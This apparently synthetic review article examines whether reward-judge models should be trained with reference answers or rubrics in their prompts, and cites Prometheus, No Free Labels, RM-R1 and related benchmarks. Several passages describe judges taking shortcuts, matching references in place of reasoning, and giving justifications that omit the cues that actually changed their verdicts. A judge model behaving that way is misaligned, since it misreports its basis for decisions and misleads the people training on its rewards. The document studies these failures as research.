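# Reference answers and rubrics in the training prompts of reward judges

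## How reward judges are trained and where a reference or rubric can enter

A reward judge is a language model that reads a task and one or more responses and gives a score or a preference, which is used as a reward for training another model. That other model, called the policy, is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kinds of output that received higher numbers. Many recent judges, called generative reward models, write an assessment before they score. The written assessment is the judge's trace, and the score, correct/incorrect label or preferred response at the end is its verdict.

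When developers train a reward judge, they can add text to its prompt, such as a reference answer or a rubric. This makes correct verdicts easier to reach, but the judge may also learn to compare responses with the text instead of working out what is right, which would be a problem whenever the text is missing or wrong.

Some tasks need no judge. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which uses reward judges across a range of domains, points out that the answers in GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems, are typically shorter than two words, so a simple rule can check them. No such rule exists for a summary or a piece of advice. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human preferences as a domain without ground-truth verifiers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu,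 Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that the criteria for such tasks are also more varied and that often no reference exists. A person or a model therefore has to read the response, and people are too slow and expensive for the volumes that reinforcement learning needs.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise judge scores each response separately. Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-GRM, for example, gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, as the judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does, with no ties allowed. Pairwise judges cannot score a single response on its own. Comparing n candidates takes n − 1 judgments in a knockout tournament, or n(n − 1)/2 if every response is compared with every other.

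The formats overlap. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts two responses into one prompt and asks for a score for each. Checking a solution is a pointwise task with only two verdicts, correct and incorrect. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) scores a solution by the probability that the judge's final word is "Yes", averaged over 32 traces.

A pointwise judge has to decide whether a response agrees with the reference, while a pairwise judge only has to decide which of two responses is closer to it. In RefMatch, one of the prompts they tried, Shi and colleagues instruct the judge to pick the output that more closely resembles the reference in meaning and style.

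### One training step

In an example problem from Zhang and colleagues, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix at $10 a month, plus a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. How much does he save? The response being judged overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at 80% of $10, or $8, so it reaches a total of $18 and answers 42. The bundle actually costs $16, so the total is $26 and the saving is $34.

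Call the task $x$, the response or pair of responses $y$, and any extra material in the prompt $m$. The developers hold a label $v^\star$, the known right verdict, which here is "incorrect". From the prompt $(x, y, m)$ the judge samples a group of $G$ outputs, each consisting of a trace $z_i$ and a verdict $v_i$. In outcome-only training the reward depends on the verdict alone:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_i = v^\star \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

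Reward values vary between projects. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses +1 and −1, as do Liu and colleagues, whose pointwise judge earns +1 for giving the best response the highest score. For JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues give 2 points for ranking two responses in the right order, −1.5 for failing to, and smaller bonuses for scores close to the labelled ones. They also reward correct formatting. None of these rewards depends on whether the judge's reasoning is sound.

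The usual algorithm for learning from such rewards is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for models that solve mathematics problems. GRPO measures each output against the rest of its group. The result is the output's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in output $i$ receives the same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

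Suppose the judge writes eight traces on Tim's problem and three end in the right verdict, "incorrect". The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so those three traces get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the case. Filtering out such cases before this stage can avoid this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, first sample eight outputs per prompt and keep only the cases that their judge got right two to six times.

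### What the extra material can be

A reference answer is a solution or response that the developers believe is good, though they may be wrong. It is placed beside the response being assessed. For Tim's problem, it could be just the number 34 or the full working.

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a checklist is a rubric of yes/no items. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes a rubric for task $x$ as a set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and the reward as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is response $y$'s score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. A supplied rubric is included in the judge's prompt. Tim's rubric might include "applies the discount to both services". A generated rubric is written for the case at hand by the judge or a model paired with it. For example, DeepSeek-GRM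 writes its own principles before its critique. A rubric generated from only the task and the responses adds no outside knowledge of the answer.

A hint states the right verdict in the prompt. Liu and colleagues used hints to prepare data for the first stage of training because their models rarely produced right verdicts on some cases. They added the identity of the best response to the end of the prompt and kept the outputs that agreed with it. The models sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

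*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself with a fuller prompt, ranks the extra prompt material by how far it presupposes the solution. The further it does, the greater the risk that the learner memorises it. For a judge, a hint that states the verdict is the extreme case, since the verdict is all the judge has to find. With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare the response against it to reach the verdict. Rubrics could fall almost anywhere on the scale. "The final answer is 34" is a reference answer written as a criterion, while "shows its working" reveals almost nothing. So whether rubric-trained judges behave like reference-trained ones may depend a good deal on how the rubric items are worded.

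### Two traces, one reward

When the prompt includes the reference answer, 34, the judge can reach the right verdict on Tim's problem through two quite different traces. In one, it compares the response's answer, 42, with the reference and marks the response incorrect because they differ. In the other, it works out that two services at $10 cost $20, the discount reduces that to $16, Netflix brings the total to $26, and 60 − 26 is 34. It then marks the response incorrect because the response counted only one of the two services. Both outputs earn a reward of 1 and the same advantage.

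The reward can even favour comparing with the reference over solving the problem. Suppose that in a group of eight traces, four compare and all reach the right verdict, while four solve and one gets it wrong. The seven right outputs get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the average is +0.38 for comparing and −0.38 for solving. This example assumes that comparing is more reliable, which is plausible when the reference is right and the answer is a short number, but much less clear for an essay.

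A reward based only on the outcome does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones, even when the prompt contains no reference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose between two sets of advertisements written to a length limit. Both made the same choice as a human expert, but o3 found three of the expert's four reasons and o3-mini found none. The o3 model checked the length, whereas o3-mini gave one response credit for saying that its advertisements were under 100 characters.

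Outcome-only training may widen the gap between how often a judge reaches the right verdict and how accurately it judges individual criteria. In the STEP-GRM paper, Chen and colleagues used a set of human preferences to compare a judge before and after such training. Its verdict accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. This is one comparison on one dataset, though one would expect this pattern when the reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasoning.

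### Four places of entry

Where the reference enters determines whether a judge can learn to compare responses with it. The reference can be in the judge's prompt during both training and use, as in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, where judges take a reference and supply rewards to a policy. The judge then still needs to compare responses with references after training, and the main concern is the quality of the references. Shi and colleagues supply references during use without training the judge to compare responses with them. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the references, and a smaller model reads them while assessing its own responses.

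The reference can also be privileged information, meaning that it appears in the judge's prompt during training but never in use. In the simplest version, developers delete the reference after training, which leaves the judge with a kind of prompt it was never trained on. STEP-GRM instead has the judge write its trace without the reference rubric. The same model then rereads the trace with the rubric in its prompt, and training gives more weight to the tokens that the rubric makes more likely.

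A third option is to put the reference only in the prompt of a teacher, a model that writes training data for the judge. Zhang and colleagues gave their teacher a reference solution along with each response, kept the reasoning traces that ended in the right verdict, and trained the judge on those traces without the reference. Filtering by verdict alone had not been enough, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. On Tim's problem, the trained judge wrote its own expected answer for the faulty step, $16, and gave the wrong solution a score of 0.0015. A conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, gave it 0.999.

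*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) argues against giving the teacher more information than the student, because a student can reproduce a text only from information in its own input. Its teacher therefore gets the same inputs as the student, and the known preferences are used only to select which samples to keep. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) gives the reference answer to the teacher and only the question to the student. To work around this imbalance, the student writes the rubric itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the text it wrote.

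Finally, the reference can enter through the label alone. *Reward Reasoning Model* had small models answer questions with known answers, ran a rule-based checker over the responses, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. About 180,000 of the roughly 420,000 pairs in its training pool came from this process. The judge's prompt held the question and the two responses, and the known answer only determined which verdict earned the reward. Such a judge is reference-free in the sense that its prompt contains no reference in training or in use, but building these pairs still required questions with known answers.

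### Telling comparison from reasoning

Reading the traces will not settle which method a judge uses. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped superficial cues in the prompt and recorded how often verdicts changed and how often the judge's justification mentioned the cue. Mentions were rare, even where verdicts shifted sharply. A judge could likewise write out a tidy solution to Tim's problem after the reference had already settled the verdict. Experimenters therefore have to change the prompt and watch the verdict. Two idealised judges, one that only compares final answers and one that only solves, would respond as follows:

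| Prompt | Judge that compares | Judge that solves | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 34, response 42 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| No reference, response 42 | a guess | incorrect | incorrect |
| Wrong reference 42, response 42 | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Reference 34, response "$408 over a year" | incorrect | correct | correct |

The last row detects only shallow matching, since a judge that compares meanings could pass it by dividing 408 by 12. This kind of test is more informative when good answers differ in substance, such as two proofs that use different methods.

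In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) designed a wrong-reference test for factual questions. Each question has an original reference, a swapped reference, and a candidate answer matching each, which makes four pairings of reference and answer. They count a verdict as correct when it follows the reference in the prompt, even a swapped one, and measure how far accuracy drops after the swap. A judge that only compared the answer with the reference would show no drop. Lee and colleagues treat a large drop as a failure to follow instructions, which is fair if the job is to grade against an answer key. The drop is also evidence that the judge drew on its own knowledge as well as comparing.

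Removing the reference is the most direct test and the easiest to misread. Accuracy may fall because the judge never learned to solve problems, or because these problems are too hard for any model of its size. A crossed test can separate the two explanations: one judge is trained with references and another without, on the same cases, and each is then tested with and without a reference. If the reference-trained judge does worse than the other when neither has a reference, its training is probably the cause. The difficulty of the problems is the more likely cause if both do equally badly.

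## The case for giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell whether a response has solved it. The simplest remedy is to put the answer in the judge's prompt. Supporters of this approach see comparing responses with a reference as the judge's job rather than a shortcut, much as an examiner grades from an answer key.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of the argument in *Prometheus*. Without a rubric or reference answer, a judge has to decide which aspects of the task matter, estimate what a good answer would be, and then assess the response against both. A rubric specifies what matters and a reference answer provides the good answer, so the judge can concentrate on the assessment. If the argument is right, a judge could usefully grade answers to problems well beyond its own ability.

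### What Prometheus was trained on, and what removing the reference cost

Prometheus was a small open model meant to replace GPT-4, then the usual choice for grading long responses. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, covering qualities as specific as whether a response is formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5, along with feedback justifying the score. This produced 100,000 training examples. Each prompt contained an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer that would score a 5. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-Chat to write the feedback followed by the score, without using reinforcement learning.

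To see what each ingredient contributed, they retrained the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version with one ingredient missing, and separately tried other starting models. The numbers below are Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and GPT-4's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether the in-house test's rubrics had appeared in training.

| Version of the 7B judge | Seen rubrics | Unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
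|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback (score only) | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Starting from Llama-2 | 0.839 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Starting from Vicuna | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.430 |
| Starting from Code-Llama | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.470 |

Removing the reference hurt performance the most in every column, which Kim and colleagues take as support for their argument. But their in-house test favors judges that have a reference. For each instruction in the training data, GPT-4 wrote two responses meant to earn a 5, one of which became the reference, and weaker responses meant to earn specific lower scores. Kim and colleagues built the in-house test the same way. A judge can do well on such data by measuring how far a response falls short of the reference, because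 GPT-4 wrote both the reference and the best response to the same brief.

The results on Vicuna Bench are less favourable to matching. Its 80 prompts come from outside the project, other models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 graded them afterwards. Removing the reference lowers performance by 0.108 and removing the rubric lowers it by 0.102, a gap too small to matter with 80 prompts. On seen rubrics, the losses were 0.218 and 0.023. The rubric may have mattered so little there because GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit its rubric, so a judge could often guess the criterion from the instruction. Even on Vicuna Bench, GPT-4 supplied both the references and the target scores, so the reference could help partly by showing the judge which answers GPT-4 scores highly.

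A reference answer did not make a small model a good judge without extra training. Llama-2-Chat 7B, given both the rubric and the reference but not the extra training, scored only 0.485, 0.463 and 0.175 on the same three tests, lower on each than the judge trained without references.

Kim and colleagues also compared the 13B version's scores with human scores. Over 45 items, each with its own rubric, the correlation was 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4. They excluded coding and mathematics questions from this comparison, where a judge's inability to solve the task would probably matter most.

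### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) directly tested the link between solving a question and grading answers to it. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an established set of conversational tasks, and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with reference answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts marked each response as correct or incorrect. After dropping the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, the researchers had 1,036 single responses to grade and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

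Five of the six models then served as judges. Because the same models had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each judge could answer. They ran every judge with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with a human-written one. They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

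Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A judge that agrees with the analysts 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%, has a kappa of 0.6. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o were:

| Task, and whether GPT-4o could answer the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, could answer | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
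| Single response, could not answer | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Pair, could answer | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pair, could not answer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's unaided verdicts were only a little better than chance on questions it could not answer, and a human reference brought them close to its best. This is strong evidence for the position. Such questions are presumably harder to judge in other ways too, but supplying the answer would not have helped so much if those were the main obstacle. An average over all questions would hide most of the problem, because a capable judge can answer the majority of them.

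The link is weaker for weaker judges. With no reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, had a kappa of 0.12 on pairs where it could answer the question and 0.16 where it could not. Evidently, it could solve a problem without using the solution when judging. When Krumdick and colleagues put its own answer into the prompt, agreement on the questions it could answer rose from 0.12 to 0.45. GPT-4o's rise from 0.51 to 0.78 fits the same pattern. So a reference helps partly, at least on pairs, by making a judge use an answer it could have found itself. That part of the benefit might be available without an outside reference, for example by having the judge solve the problem before it reads the responses.

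Krumdick and colleagues also claim that a weak judge with good references can outperform a strong judge with synthetic ones. This holds for single responses, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own references. On pairs, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

A model can also write the reference. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, its answers worked about as well as human references once people had checked them. Kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with human references, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 0.50 with an unrelated reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Checking is therefore essential, but it has not always been done for popular benchmarks. Of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One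 gave the area of a triangle as 0 and concluded that its corners lay on a line, when the area is 3.

Even a judge that only compares responses with a reference has to recognise when differently worded solutions agree, which takes more than measuring text similarity. Krumdick and colleagues tried picking whichever response was most similar to the human reference. Word overlap, measured with the standard ROUGE metric, gave a kappa of 0.26. The best of three text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that their meanings can be compared, gave 0.38. Judges given the same references scored from 0.50 to 0.87.

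These questions mostly have one right answer, and the analysts could see the human references when they marked the responses. That seems reasonable for an accounting calculation, but it would be a more serious problem for an essay, because the labels would partly reflect how close each response was to the reference.

### References for open-ended tasks

Shi and colleagues extend the case to instruction-following, where there is often no single right answer. In their main prompt, RefEval, the judge decides which of two outputs follows the instruction better, with the reference as an example of a successful output. The judge should check facts against the reference, see how closely each output matches it, and mark down content that it lacks. Under RefMatch, their matching-only prompt, an output that fails the instruction gets no credit for sharing words with the reference.

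The researchers tested RefEval and RefMatch, two prompts that tell the judge how to use a reference answer, on 11 open models. The 1,385 test pairs came from five datasets with human preference labels, and GPT-4o wrote the references. RefEval agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time, RefMatch 77.7%, and the researchers' own reference-free prompt 73.7%. Two older prompts that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it scored 74.0% and 74.8%, so much of the benefit depended on the instructions that came with the reference.

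Matching alone produced most of the improvement for these judges, which were all weaker than the model that wrote the references. But when GPT-4o judged using references it wrote itself, RefMatch scored 84.6%, below both the reference-free prompt at 86.8% and RefEval at 87.6%. This is probably because a strong judge has useful information of its own about the two outputs, and an instruction to match makes it ignore some of that information. RefEval also tended to help stronger open models less. Compared with the reference-free prompt, it raised Mistral-7B's score by 8.4 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 0.3, and lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's by 0.9.

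Better references can still help a strong judge. On a set of 319 pairs designed to mislead judges, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after a human editor, who did not see the outputs being compared, revised some of the references. However, Shi and colleagues edited references only for 23 pairs that GPT-4o had previously misjudged, so the edits could hardly have lowered its score.

The most relevant result for reward judges comes from training a policy. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new responses per instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The best and worst responses formed a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to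 the rejected one.

The benchmarks were AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, on which a strong model compares the policy's outputs with GPT-4's. Compared with the same procedure using a reference-free judge, references added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard:

| Policy and benchmark | After fine-tuning on references | Plus DPO, reference-free judge | Plus DPO, reference-guided judge |
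|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 53.9 | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 42.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 48.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 56.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 |

The margins of error on Arena-Hard overlap for both policies, so the gains there are less certain than those on AlpacaEval. In all four rows, the reference-free judge accounts for most of the improvement over fine-tuning alone. Both judges had already trained on the reference answers as text, but having the right one in the prompt still helped. ROUGE did much worse as a reward, reaching 56.4 for Llama on AlpacaEval. ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model, did about as well as the reference-guided judge. It was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval for Llama and behind on both benchmarks for Qwen.

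The improvement was especially large on coding and mathematics. It was smaller on creative tasks for the Qwen policy, but still considerable for Llama. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference on open-ended tasks is harder and requires more thorough prior training. Another possibility is that similarity to one good poem is a poor measure of another poem's quality.

They repeated the Llama experiment with references from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. The gain over the reference-free judge shrank to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but grew to 16.6 on Arena-Hard. These mixed results make it hard to say how much the quality of the reference matters for training a policy.

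### The same judges with and without a reference

Two benchmarks make the comparison more simply, by running the same judges on the same items with and without the reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 reasoning questions with short, checkable answers, each paired with one correct and one incorrect response. The judge sees one response at a time and decides whether it is correct. In *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judges choose between two responses to a legal task, and the 1,331 pairs cover tasks ranging from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. The table gives accuracy in per cent for selected judges.

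| Benchmark | Judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | Qwen3-32B | 78.90 | 95.80 |
| VerifyBench | Qwen3-4B | 74.40 | 92.00 |
| VerifyBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.00 | 83.25 |
| VerifyBench | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.50 | 44.15 |
| LegalRewardBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.81 |
| LegalRewardBench | GPT-5.2 | 80.54 | 88.73 |
| LegalRewardBench | Qwen3-14B | 77.84 | 86.14 |
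| LegalRewardBench | Kimi-K2.5 | 80.65 | 83.43 |

Yan and colleagues tested 12 judges with and without a reference answer, and 11 scored 5.6 to 19 points lower without it. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, scored below chance (50%) in both conditions. Qwen3-4B scored 92.00% with references, beating the 80.15% that Qwen3-235B scored without them, despite the larger model having almost 60 times as many parameters. Being able to use a smaller judge matters because, as Yan and colleagues point out, running a judge that writes out its reasoning can take about as much compute as generating the policy's responses.

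Judges that are more accurate at this kind of checking also seem to train better policies. Yan and colleagues trained a 3B model on mathematics problems using judges of varying quality, all of which were given reference answers. Judges that did well on VerifyBench produced larger improvements, and poor ones could leave the policy worse than it was before training.

The legal results show that a reference still helps a recent frontier model. They probably overstate the effect, because annotators drew partly on the reference answers when they wrote the rubrics behind the preference labels. A judge given the reference sees some of the material that determined the label. Even so, two judges did worse on legal writing with the reference. GPT-4o fell from 68.55% to 65.32% and Kimi-K2.5 from 71.77% to 66.53%, while the other three improved. With only 124 writing pairs, these declines are just a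 few verdicts each, but legal writing is also the part of the benchmark where good responses can differ most.

### Having a reference and training with one

Most of this evidence comes from showing the judge a reference at the time of judging. It is a good reason to supply a correct reference whenever one exists, but we can infer much less from it about how a judge changes when its prompt contains a reference throughout training.

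VerifyBench includes models trained specifically to check responses against references, and the training helps small ones. xVerify-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, scored 82.50% with references, nearly twice the score of Llama-3.2-1B. But the comparison with and without references covers only general-purpose models, so it doesn't show whether the specialised ones can judge without references.

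The Prometheus ablation comes closer, since Kim and colleagues retrained the judge without references. They also cite its result when they advise users about judging without a reference, which suggests that the test prompts lacked references too. If so, the fall from 0.860 to 0.642 combines the effects of different training and a harder test. Separating them requires testing both versions of the judge with and without references. JudgeLM, a paper on another 2023 judge, reports part of such a test.

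In one test, Kim and colleagues had Prometheus, which was trained with references, score pairs of responses without them. It scored each response separately, and they checked whether the response that people preferred got the higher score. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13B version scored the preferred response higher 79.19% of the time, compared with 73.76% for the Llama model it started from. On human judgments from MT-Bench, it did so 57.72% of the time, up from 52.34%. Training with references therefore did not prevent the judge from working without them, at least on general preferences. Kim and colleagues did not run this test on the version they trained without references, so it is unknown whether that training would have produced a larger gain.

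## The case for training the judge without a reference answer

Judges are often most needed for tasks where nobody has a reference answer. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection to older evaluation methods, which compare a response with an answer fixed in advance. *Reward Reasoning Model* makes the same objection to reinforcement learning that needs checkable answers. The argument is that a judge that will work without references should also train without them. Known answers still help, but only to decide whether a verdict earns a reward.

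Most researchers who train judges without a reference answer don't test what effect including one would have, so their case rests on how well the resulting judges work.

### Prompts and labels

In JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues use one of the plainest prompts. They tell the judge to reason step by step before scoring both answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses a similar list of criteria.

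*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also invites the judge to write its own reference answer "when helpful". Its pointwise prompt asks the judge to give an example of an ideal answer if possible, then compare the response with it. The paper reports that the judges learned to compare responses with self-written references, but training may only have strengthened a behavior the prompts already asked for. A second pairwise prompt, which has the judge plan its evaluation first, gave similar results. It also invites a reference answer, so comparing the two pairwise prompts does not show how much writing one helps.

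Training also requires pairs in which one response is known to be better. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 of these without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong answer. For 17,000 real user requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the worse response may read well but misses what the user asked. This gives open-ended requests a known correct verdict, although a response can also be worse in other ways.

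To reward guessing less often, Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the judge only when it chose correctly with the responses in both orders. A judge that guesses independently each time earns this reward a quarter of the time, and one that always chooses the first response never earns it. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark built from tasks with checkable answers, the change raised the share of pairs that their 8B judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, but lowered its accuracy on a single order from 59.2% to 58.4%.

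Think-J begins with 707 example traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Huang and colleagues removed the long reasoning from each trace and kept the short explanation at the end, because they expected one key factor to settle most verdicts. They then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first was GRPO with a reward based mainly on the verdict. The second used another model, called a critic, whose prompt specified which response to favour, and which wrote a trace to match. Only the critic's prompt contained this hint. The critic supplied a bad trace as a negative example when the judge had been right, and a good trace when the judge had been wrong.

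### Where the gains appear

Reinforcement learning without references improves judges. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, Huang and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's score from 68.8% to 80.8% using GRPO alone. Starting from the shortened traces raised it to 84.1%, but starting from the full-length traces gave 78.7%, less than GRPO alone.

Chen and colleagues compared JudgeLRM with the same 7B model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, JudgeLRM had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 75.05, compared with 67.98 for the fine-tuned model. The advantage was greater in domains where more tasks needed reasoning, although that trend is based on only five domains.

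*Reward Reasoning Model* includes a cleaner test of what reasoning adds. DirectJudge has the same starting models and training data as the paper's main judges, called RRM, but outputs a verdict without a trace. These are their accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
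| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning helps a lot on the reasoning tasks and has mixed effects elsewhere. The larger judge loses 4 points on Chat Hard. J1's 70B judge shows a similar pattern, with training raising its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%, but on human preferences only from 65.9% to 66.3%. J1's 8B judge is a partial exception, gaining 4.5 points on correctness and 3.9 on preferences. The largest gains come on tasks where reference answers are easiest to obtain, which is a problem for a position that starts from the need to judge open-ended tasks.

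All of these results date from 2025, and even within that year, claims to be the best judge of a given size were soon outdated. On three parts of PPE Correctness, RRM-32B scored 80.7% with a single trace per pair, while J1's 70B judge scored 78.2% with a vote over 32 traces. Comparisons between versions of the same model should stay valid longer, but as the STEP-GRM comparison showed, a judge with more accurate verdicts doesn't necessarily give better reasons.

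### RM-R1: solve the problem first, or write a rubric

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the most structured of these methods. Its prompt tells the judge to first classify the task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning includes mathematics, coding and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat includes open-ended conversation, rewriting for style and questions about safety.

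On a reasoning task, the judge first solves the problem itself, then uses its solution to check the responses for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. On a chat task, it writes a rubric for the question, weights each item, justifies its choices and uses the rubric to compare the two responses. The prompt also requires the judge to quote or summarise the responses as support. Chen and colleagues treat the two kinds of task differently because correctness matters most in mathematics and code, where a general rubric may be less useful than a solution.

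Training has two stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate just under 9,000 traces from stronger models, about 12% of the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the initial traces, and roughly a quarter were wrong, mostly on harder chat tasks. OpenAI's o3 then rewrote the wrong ones with the right verdict in view. In the second stage, the judge trains with GRPO on 64,000 pairs. It writes seven traces for each pair and receives a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

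Chen and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Plus a rubric for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
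| Plus sorting tasks and solving first | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Plus imitation before reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Sorting tasks and solving first added 2.1 points on reasoning. The imitation stage then lowered the reasoning score by 1.1 points and raised the Chat score by 3.0, or about 11 of its 358 pairs. Differences this small could partly be noise.

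The ability to solve problems seems to matter more than an instruction to do so. Chen and colleagues also trained judges from models that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces. These judges skipped the imitation stage, and their prompt asked only for an evaluation and a verdict. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors, the 14B version scored 90.5%, compared with 75.4% for the 14B judge that started from an ordinary Qwen model and was told to solve the problem first.

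RM-R1 also provides the best evidence that reasoning helps on open-ended tasks. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B model to output only the verdict, and it scored 90.9% on RewardBench, almost matching RM-R1's 91.4%. But on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios, it scored only 65.9%, compared with 73.0% for RM-R1. So the pattern in *Reward Reasoning Model* and J1 may depend on the benchmark as well as on the kind of task.

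### When the judge's own solution is wrong

A solution that the judge writes in its trace works much like a supplied reference. The judge compares the responses with it, and this comparison may decide the verdict. However, nobody has checked the solution, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

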